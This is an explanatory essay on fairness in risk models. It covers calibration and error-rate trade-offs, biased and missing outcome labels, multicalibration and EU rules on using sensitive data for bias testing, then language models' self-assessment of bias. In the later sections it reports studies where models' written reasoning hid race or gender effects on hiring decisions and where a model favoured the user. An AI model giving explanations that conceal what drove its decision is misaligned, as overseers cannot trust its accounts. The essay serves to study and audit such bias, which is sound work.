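A court or a bank cannot tell from calibration alone whether a model treats different groups of people fairly. If the model's confidence scores are calibrated in every group, predictions scored at 80% are correct about 80% of the time in each one. That rules out some kinds of unfairness, but the model can still make one kind of mistake, such as a false positive, more often for some groups than for others. The records it learned from can also be wrong in ways that no score computed from them could reveal.

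### Two calibrated groups with different errors

Group calibration means that calibration holds separately within each group. If $S$ is the predicted probability of an outcome, $Y$ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $G$ is the person's group, then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\, G = g) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } g.$$

Other fairness criteria concern which people a model flags, usually those whose score is above some cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged. By these criteria, a model is fair only if both rates are the same in every group.

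Suppose a tool estimates the chance that police will arrest a defendant again within two years. It gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and flags everyone who gets 0.8. A score of 0.8 means it predicts a new arrest with 80% confidence, and a score of 0.1 means it predicts no new arrest with 90% confidence. Half of group A gets 0.8, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
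|---|---|---|
| New arrests among people scored 0.8 | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| New arrests among people scored 0.1 | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| New arrests overall | 45% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 550 (18%) | 40 of 760 (5%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 450 (11%) | 80 of 240 (33%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not be arrested again is more than three times as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in group B. Any given score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups, but the tool gives a score of 0.8 to more people in group A. A fifth of those people will not be arrested again. Group A also has fewer people overall who will not be arrested again, so the flagged ones make up a larger share of them.

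### When the criteria can't all hold

A public argument over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, was about this difference. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, and other critics of the report replied that a given rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

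Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. The tool was approximately calibrated for both Black and white defendants, but its error rates differed at every cut-off she examined. Among defendants with no new recorded offence, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

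Her explanation is a short piece of arithmetic. Let $p$ be the base rate, meaning the share of a group with the outcome, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have it. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}),$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the example, PPV is 0.8 in both groups. For group A the formula gives (0.45/0.55) × 0.25 × 0.889, or 18%, and for group B it gives (0.24/0.76) × 0.25 × 0.667, or 5%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have the same FPR and the same FNR, unless every flag is correct. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

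A model can be calibrated within each group without having equal PPV across groups. Suppose a model gives one group scores of 0.89 and 0.18 and another group scores of 0.67 and 0.05. If the base rates are 50% and 20% respectively, the scores can be calibrated in both groups and produce the same error rates at a cut-off of 0.5 (10% false positives and 20% false negatives). But a flag would be right 89% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second.

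In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The first condition is group calibration. The second is that people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who won't have it also get the same average score in both groups. None of these conditions depends on a cut-off. In the example, the two groups' averages are 0.72 and 0.57 for people with a new arrest, and 0.23 and 0.14 for people without one.

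The reason is easy to see. Let $y$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $x$ the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, so

$$p = (1-p)\,x + p\,y, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so $p$ must be too, unless $y = 1$. In that case $x$ must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

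The result also applies to approximate fairness. A model can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. A judge who estimates risks in her head faces the same limits as an algorithm. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee fairness. One way to meet the conditions would be to give everyone the same score, which would be as uninformative as Model B.

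### Choosing a criterion means weighing harms

The court in the example could equalise the error rates by leaving 107 of the 500 high scorers in group A unflagged and flagging 76 of the 800 low scorers in group B, with both sets chosen at random. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 14% and a false negative rate of 30%. But the total number of errors would rise from 270 to 395, and a flag would be right 80% of the time in group A and only 61% in group B. The people flagged at random would also have reason to complain. A tool with better information about each defendant could equalise the rates with smaller drawbacks, but they wouldn't disappear unless the tool became perfect or the base rates converged.

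Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose the court jails them for a year and releases everyone else. Among people who would not have been arrested again, members of group A spend an average of 2.2 months in jail and members of group B 0.6 months. Chouldechova shows that under such a rule, the gap between the groups' averages always equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

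Now suppose the court uses the same scores, with the same calibration, to offer job training to everyone it flags. The disadvantage now falls mainly on group B instead of group A. In group B, a third of the people who are heading for another arrest get no help, compared with a ninth in group A.

The cut-off also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A score of 0.8 doesn't measure how bad a year in jail is for someone who would have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the ratio is 2.6, the court should flag anyone with a risk above 28%. If it is 15, the threshold falls to 6%, and the court should flag everyone in the example.

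There is a reasonable case for keeping calibration as the standard, because unequal error rates can come from real uncertainty about outcomes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a forecaster who gives every day in one city an 80% chance of rain and every day in another 20%, and it rains on those proportions of days. The first city's mayor objects that her dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's dry days. That is true, but nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry. They also point to Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the estimated risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalize the error rates would help no one.

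This defence is strong for predictions about rain or genes, but much weaker for predictions about loans or arrests. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that incomes in a group may be low because of past discrimination, and that a society may then want to depart from accurate predictions. People looking at the same reliability diagram can disagree about whether it should.

### Two worlds with the same records

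This section has so far treated the recorded outcomes as correct, but court records miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Chouldechova notes that, according to FBI figures, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded in her data as not reoffending probably did.

That matters most if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another. Suppose the records show 300 new arrests per 1,000 people in group A and 150 in group B. At least two different situations could have produced those records.

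| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests per 1,000 people, both worlds | 300 | 150 |
| First world: police catch | 50% of reoffenders | 50% of reoffenders |
| First world: people who reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| Second world: police catch | 75% of reoffenders | 37.5% of reoffenders |
| Second world: people who reoffend | 400 | 400 |

In the first world, people in group A reoffend twice as often as people in group B. In the second, the two groups reoffend equally often, and the whole recorded difference between them comes from policing. We can make the worlds match in every other recorded detail, such as age, address and criminal record.

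A model trained on these records will be the same in both worlds, because training uses only the records. If group membership is its only input, it will give group A a score of 0.30 and group B a score of 0.15, and those scores are perfectly calibrated to arrests in either world. Every check computed from the records, whether of calibration or of error rates, will also give the same results in both worlds. A new test for bias that flagged 90% of datasets from the second world would also flag 90% of datasets from the first.

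More records wouldn't help. With a million instead of a thousand, the model's epistemic uncertainty about the chance of an arrest would shrink to almost nothing, but we still couldn't tell the worlds apart. That takes evidence from outside the records, such as surveys that ask crime victims or offenders about crimes the police never solved. These surveys have errors too, but the errors don't all come from the police.

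The argument doesn't show that any particular set of records is biased. The first world is as possible as the second, and assuming either without evidence is guessing.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American insurers and hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

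The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. According to SCAN Health Plan's slide presentation on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients.

Suppose two patients are equally ill with heart disease and diabetes. Treatment costs 10,000 dollars a year for the white patient and 7,000 for the Black patient, who sees a doctor less often. If a model predicts both costs correctly, a programme that enrols everyone with a predicted cost above 8,000 dollars will take the white patient and leave out the Black patient. The model's prediction intervals could have perfect coverage in both groups, and the programme would still exclude a patient who is just as ill as one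 it enrols.

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they could compare the scores with signs of illness in the patients' medical data as well as with costs. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports. The researchers and the manufacturer together built a version that predicted a mix of cost and the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

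The fix was to predict something other than costs, because adjusting the old scores to match costs better could not have solved the problem. Even the new target, the number of chronic conditions, is probably imperfect, since a condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, and patients with poor access to care have more undiagnosed conditions.

### Outcomes known only for people who were approved

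In lending, some of the outcomes are missing altogether, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

Suppose two groups each sent a bank 1,000 loan applications that looked alike on paper. Loan officers approved 900 applicants from group A, of whom 810 repaid, and 300 from group B, of whom 270 repaid. In both groups, 90% of borrowers repaid, so a model that gives every applicant a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated on all the loans the bank has made.

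The bank can narrow group A's true repayment rate to between 81%, if none of the 100 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 91%, if all of them would have. For group B, which had 700 rejected applicants, the range is 27% to 97%. Perhaps the officers talked to group B's applicants and picked out the 300 safest, in which case 0.90 is too high for the rest. Or perhaps they turned most of the group away out of prejudice, and the rejected applicants were as good as those they approved. The bank's records are the same either way, so this is another case in which the bank can't use a score to find out which is true.

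The bank can get the missing evidence by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it lends to 50 of them and 40 repay, the estimated repayment rate for this group is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 91%, which is still wide but much narrower than before. The bank loses money on the ten defaults, and it can't rely on the estimate for future applicants if the economy changes. Data from other lenders may cost less, but it only helps if those lenders didn't reject the same people.

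Courts have the same difficulty with defendants they keep in jail, who get no chance to show that they would have stayed out of trouble. Randomly releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous is much harder to defend than making a few risky loans.

### Multicalibration

A defender of calibration can answer that the problem is that it was checked too coarsely. Suppose a bank could sort 1,000 applicants from a poor neighbourhood into 500 with a 10% risk of default and 500 with an 80% risk. The neighbourhood brings in little business, so the bank doesn't bother and gives everyone a risk of 45%. This score is perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood, and the bank then rejects all the applicants, including the 500 reliable borrowers.

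Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to prevent this. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap. The list might include every group defined by a combination of up to four features in the application form. If the reliable borrowers form one of these groups, their scores must be approximately calibrated too.

Their algorithm works as follows:

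1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Take one group on the list and one narrow band of scores. For the people who are in both, compare the average score with the share who had the outcome. Skip the comparison if there are too few of them.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift the scores of all these people by the difference, without going below 0 or above 1.
4. Go through all the groups and bands again and again until nothing needs correcting. Then give everyone in the same band that band's average score.

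Suppose 400 borrowers are split evenly into young women, of whom 10% default, older women (30%), young men (30%) and older men (50%). Every borrower starts with a score of 0.5, and the algorithm's list has four groups: women, men, young people and older people. The algorithm first lowers women's scores to 0.2, because 20% of them default, and then lowers men's to 0.4. Next, it splits young people by their current score. Those at 0.2 are the young women, whose scores drop to 0.1, while young men's drop from 0.4 to 0.3. The same step for older people raises women's scores to 0.3 and men's to 0.5. Every score now matches the default rate for the borrower's age and sex, although "young women" was never on the list.

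The process has to stop, because each correction reduces the total squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, and that distance can't go below zero. The maximum number of corrections doesn't depend on how many groups are on the list.

The algorithm reuses the same data, and its earlier corrections determine what it checks next, so it could fit quirks of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add random noise to the results of the comparisons in step 2, a technique borrowed from privacy research, so that the corrections also hold for new people.

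Multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy the way forcing error rates to be equal does. When it changes a model's predictions a lot, the new predictions are provably closer to the true probabilities.

### What multicalibration needs from outside

The number of cases required is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\ln |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups, $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Long lists are cheap. With 20 yes-or-no features, the combinations of exactly four make 77,520 groups, which need less than four times as much data as a list of 20. Precision is expensive, since halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by 45. Halving the minimum group size multiplies it by 2.8.

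For those 77,520 groups, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a minimum share of 5%, the expression comes to about 100 trillion. This is a worst-case upper limit and leaves out a constant, so a bank might get good results with a tiny fraction of that much data. But the bank would have to check the result on new cases, because the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the amount of data it has. Running time is also a problem because it grows in proportion to the number of groups, and finding the miscalibrated ones faster is, in general, a notoriously hard computational problem.

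The groups must also be identifiable from the data. If nothing on the application form distinguishes the reliable borrowers, the algorithm can't protect them. It gives no guarantee for groups below the minimum size either.

The algorithm's main limitation is that it treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. Given the arrest records from the two worlds, it would arrive at 0.30 for group A and 0.15 for group B in both. Given health costs, it would predict costs accurately for Black patients with diabetes, older Black women, and any other group on the list, but still leave out the people who spend too little on care. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address unfair data. They designed it to counter discrimination introduced during training, and for that purpose it is a real improvement on checking a few broad groups. The impossibility results still apply, since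 even the true probabilities have unequal error rates when base rates differ.

### Sensitive data for bias testing in the EU

All of these checks require knowing who belongs to which group, and a bank or hospital in the European Union may not be allowed to use that information. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, with ten exceptions. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, union membership, health and sexual orientation (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). Age and sex are not among them, so comparing error rates for women and men is legally simpler than comparing them for ethnic groups.

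The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 added a rule for this purpose to the AI Act. The new Article 4a replaces a provision in Article 10 that covered only providers of high-risk systems. It lets these providers "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A hospital that buys a risk model can therefore rely on Article 4a to test the model on its own patients.

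Six conditions apply, on top of the GDPR's own rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
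- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing if it was "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament both raised the standard to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter standard in January 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that they also wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

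The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes, and Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applies. A bank can therefore test its credit model now, before its duties for high-risk systems begin. Except for providers of high-risk systems, the permission comes with no duty to look for bias, as Article 4a states explicitly. The GDPR may also change. EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on a separate package of data-law amendments, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site Netzpolitik.

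Some of the conditions could make good testing difficult. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, would keep the data from an outside auditor, who would have to rely on the bank's own calculations. The bank may also have no data on ethnicity because it never asked for it. If it starts asking and only some applicants answer, its error rates will cover only those willing to tell a lender their ethnicity. And since the bank must delete the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect the data again to check whether the correction still works a year later.

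## Whether a model can assess its own bias

If a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications but has no data on applicants' ethnicity, a loan officer might ask the model, "Did this applicant's ethnicity affect your decision?" The officer can get a fluent answer within seconds.

Suppose the model has rejected an application from a man named Jamal and answers that his ethnicity made no difference. The answer could rest on any of three things:

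- A general view about groups. Training may have taught the model to write that ethnicity has nothing to do with repaying a loan.
- An account of its reasoning in this case. The model may point to Jamal's short credit history.
- A test of what it would have decided if the applicant's name had been Greg and the rest of the file had stayed the same.

Only the test measures the effect of group membership. The short credit history may be a real reason, but the model might have overlooked the same history in Greg's file. If $D_i(g)$ is the probability that the model approves application $i$ when the file suggests group $g$, the effect on that application is

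$$D_i(a) - D_i(b).$$

The loan officer has seen a single decision, which is evidence about only one of these terms. A human decision maker can't reliably supply the other, because she can't forget the applicant's name after reading it. A language model can decide the same case again in a new session that has no trace of the first.

### Direct questions and actual choices

A model's general views about groups are a poor guide to what it does. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared the two in 12 cases, combining four scenarios with three ways of grouping people (gender, ethnicity and political ideology). In the direct test, they told a model that someone had, for example, left home before a possible flood, and asked for the person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. In the simulations, the model wrote 100 personas for each group, such as a 42-year-old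 mother named Clara, then decided what each would do.

Disparity here is the highest group's rate of choosing an action minus the lowest group's. In one simulation by GPT-4o, 99 of 100 Asian personas followed advice to stay away from a protest and none of the Black personas did, so the disparity was at least 0.99.

| Model | Asked directly: significant cases | Mean disparity | Acting: significant cases | Mean disparity |
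|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.808 | 2 of 12 | 0.069 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 0.741 | 10 of 12 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0.000 | 9 of 12 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 0.083 | 11 of 12 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o's mean disparity of 0.083 comes almost entirely from one of the 12 cases. When asked about the political views of someone who joined a protest, the model answered "liberal" all 500 times. The disparity in the other 11 cases was practically zero.

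Li and colleagues' simulations show that a model can answer "unknown" to a question about a group and still rely heavily on the group when it acts. They don't show that GPT-4o would treat applicants unfairly, because the model was simulating people rather than judging them. The researchers also had it describe how each persona would probably behave in the scenario, which invites stereotypes. When they left out that instruction, they found no significant disparity by gender or ethnicity in the flood scenario. Some of the differences also exist in reality. Women evacuate more often than men, according to surveys, though the simulated gaps were often extreme.

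Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, came closer to decisions about people. (The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.) GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. On one of them, it correctly answered that it had too little information 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. They gave the model a list of words and had it write one of two names or group labels after each. For the names Julia and Ben and words about home and office, the score is

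$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1.$$

A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. In one test on school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

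The researchers also had models choose between people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. Across eight models, both the word test and the decision test showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the effects on decisions were smaller.

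A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength, since a model with a slight preference can make the same choice every time. "Black" and "white" are also colours with their own associations, and the word test found less bias when it used African names. Still, the pattern has also appeared with other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, but in most word tests the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

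### A self-reflection test

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tried to make models reflect on their own bias. A model first filled the blanks in a sentence that linked two names to two attributes, such as a mostly male and a mostly female occupation. It then rated its agreement with a similar sentence that named the groups. The researchers counted how often each of six models gave a stereotyped response at each step, with 200 trials per topic for each model. For gender and occupation, GPT-4o followed the stereotype in 97% of the blanks but agreed with the explicit statement only 26% of the time. For age, the figures were 72% and 0%.

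Despite its name, the second step asked the model for its opinion about men and women in general, not for an examination of its earlier answers, so the result again shows a gap between general views and choices. The two percentages also have different baselines. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would produce a stereotype 28% of the time, while one that always answered "neutral" to the open statement would score 0%. The race results for the six models, between 27% and 46%, are therefore much weaker evidence than the 97% for occupations.

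Training may widen this gap. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless answers, the models' agreement with openly stated stereotypes fell almost to zero, but their choices of names barely changed. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such training increases hidden bias because it makes models less likely to represent race internally. Whether or not that explanation is correct, a model that rejects stereotypes may only have learned which statements people prefer.

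### Written reasons for hiring decisions

A model's account of its reasoning in a particular case looks more promising, since it is at least about that case. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such accounts in hiring decisions. They gave language models versions of real résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They also told every model not to discriminate.

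In a simple version of the task, those instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, brought the gaps back. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

Bai and colleagues found bias in the opposite direction when GPT-4 assigned two candidates to two jobs. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the question "Are you biased against Black candidates?" may have no single answer, even for one model.

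The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched three commercial models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the race or gender cue flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never acknowledged it. By the rule of three, such acknowledgements probably appear for fewer than about 5% of such résumés.

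Each explanation could be reasonable by itself. Most résumés contain reasons both to interview and to reject the candidate, so a model can justify either decision without mentioning race. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model can solve a task only by working through the steps, which it doesn't need to do to screen résumés. Their experiment lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders, so the gaps could differ in a real company.

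Reasoning can change a model's decisions even if it doesn't explain them. When given text from Meta's careers page, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap if they reasoned first. The gap returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10%. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reasoning only sometimes reduced bias on the word test.

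Changing the model's internal activity did reduce the gaps reliably. Karvonen and Marks averaged this activity for each group, used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represented race or gender, and moved every case to the midpoint along it. In the four open models they tested this way, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. This also supports the view that the group cues were influencing the decisions, even though they didn't appear in the explanations.

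### Stated confidence in guesses about age

A model's confidence might be lower when it relies on a stereotype, even if its explanation doesn't reveal the stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes a small test of this from October 2026. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" for extra credit in a college biology course. Six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was a casual one about hockey tickets.

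The table shows accuracy and confidence when the models saw only the texts, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The correlations between confidence and correctness also include sessions with extra context.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
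| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 (not significant) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 (not significant) |

Higher confidence was weakly associated with right answers for one model, unrelated to correctness for two, and associated with wrong answers for three. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles Model B, since its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy but didn't help to find its errors. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, a person checking the least confident answers would have reviewed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

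Lee then revealed the true ages and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, although it had been the least accurate. Each session started afresh, so it could not learn from its explanations. But someone who read them might well have thought DeepSeek was the model most aware of its own bias.

This case study covers three short texts on one topic in one language. The texts also run against the stereotype, which makes the models look more overconfident than they might be on ordinary writing. If formal answers usually do come from older people, a model could be well calibrated in general and still fail here. The correlation analysis assumes that answers from the same session are independent, so the significance of the correlations is uncertain. Without a human comparison, the study also can't rule out that the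 task is simply hard.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

Some evidence is more favourable to self-assessment. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), Hills borrowed a question that helps people reconsider their judgments. He gave GPT-4o a word test like the one from Bai and colleagues, and the model assigned all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John. When he asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. He repeated each test more than ten times with consistent results, and other models responded similarly.

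The question can also bring out facts that the first answer omitted. When Hills asked about the claim that too much choice makes people less satisfied, GPT-4o's first answer included only the supporting evidence. Its answer to the follow-up question included the dispute over whether the effect exists. Asking it takes a few seconds, so a reviewer has good reason to try it.

However, the word test is an unusually easy case because the whole pattern is visible in the conversation. Anyone who reads the list can see that Sara got every word about family. A single rejected loan application shows no such pattern. Hills also didn't measure whether later decisions became fairer, or how often a model reports a stereotype when its answer was balanced. If a model nearly always finds a fault when asked for one, its reply doesn't help separate biased decisions from fair ones.

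### A copy that cannot see the group

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, let a model check what it would have decided without information such as a person's gender or ethnicity. They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone needs a yes-or-no decision, such as a loan or a promotion. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version removed gender and ethnicity and referred to the person as "they".

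They measured how much the log odds of "yes" differed between each answer and the answer to the blind version. A difference of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by 47, enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%. The same increase would hardly change a probability that is already close to 100%.

| Instruction | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
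| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted text shown later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers, the ones they would give without knowing a person's race and gender. Asking models to imagine not knowing this information, which is the instruction closest to introspection, did worst. Some instructions reduced the average differences between groups, and with the redacted text those differences were no longer significant, but individual answers were still far from the blind ones.

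Christian and Mazor then gave the model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had produced from only the redacted case. The model usually adopted the copy's answer. Its decisions were closer to the blind decisions than when it had no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

Giving a copy of the model a changed input is closer to an experiment than to introspection. The copy actually makes the blind decision, so nobody has to predict it, and anyone can record and repeat it. The model doesn't need any insight into its own workings, and a person who ran the two versions herself would get the same evidence.

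The success depended on the researchers having prepared the redacted cases. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when they were told only not to discriminate. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the texts it sent to the copy.

The models also didn't always accept the copy's answer. In a second test, on disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 followed the blind copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret this as the model knowingly favouring the user. A more cautious reading is that the user's identity still affected the final answer. Either way, recording the copy's answer made the effect visible.

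Blindness also has limits as a standard of fairness. A redacted file may still contain a college or an address that suggests the applicant's ethnicity. Blinding also would not fix a model like the health-cost algorithm, whose problem was the choice of outcome to predict.

### An outside audit

An auditor can run the same kind of test without relying on the model to design it or judge the result. For a language model that screens résumés, the audit could go as follows:

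1. The auditor decides which groups to compare, which outcome matters and how large a gap is acceptable. She does this before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards.
2. She collects résumés typical of the real applicants and uses the company's actual instructions to the model. A simplified test could have missed most of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found.
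3. She makes two versions of each résumé that differ only in group cues, such as the name and pronouns, and submits each in a separate session. She also submits some identical versions twice, to see how often the decision changes by chance.
4. She compares the decisions within each pair.
5. She compares outcomes by group among the real applicants.
6. She has independent experts judge which applicants were suitable, and compares the model's errors across groups.

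Suppose she tests 1,000 résumés with names that suggest a Black or a white candidate.

| | White version: interview | White version: rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Black version: interview | 260 | 80 |
| Black version: rejection | 20 | 640 |

The Black versions have an interview rate of 34% and the white versions 28%. Only the 100 pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. If the cues had no effect, the differences should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, compares the two counts:

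$$\chi^2 = \frac{(80-20)^2}{80+20} = 36.$$

Without a group effect, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the gap is about 4 to 8 percentage points. If the counts had been 50 and 50, the average gap would have been zero, but the name could still have decided the outcome for many candidates. The repeated identical résumés help show whether the name affected those outcomes or the model was just inconsistent.

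*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates a search of this kind for hiring, loans and university admissions. It uses McNemar's test to look for traits that significantly affect the model's decisions but that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Because it tests many traits, it uses a stricter significance level, which for 50 traits would be 0.1% instead of the usual 5%.

Paired cases can't detect every kind of bias. If a model rejects people with career breaks, changing a woman's name to a man's leaves the break in place, and the model rejects both versions. Comparing outcomes among real applicants would reveal that women do worse, but not whether the rejections were justified. To judge that, the auditor needs labels that don't come from the model or from the company's past decisions. Recruiters could rate the résumés without names, and the auditor could then compare how often the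 model rejects suitable women and suitable men. The recruiters may share a prejudice against career breaks, so later job performance would be useful evidence too, though it exists only for people the company hired.

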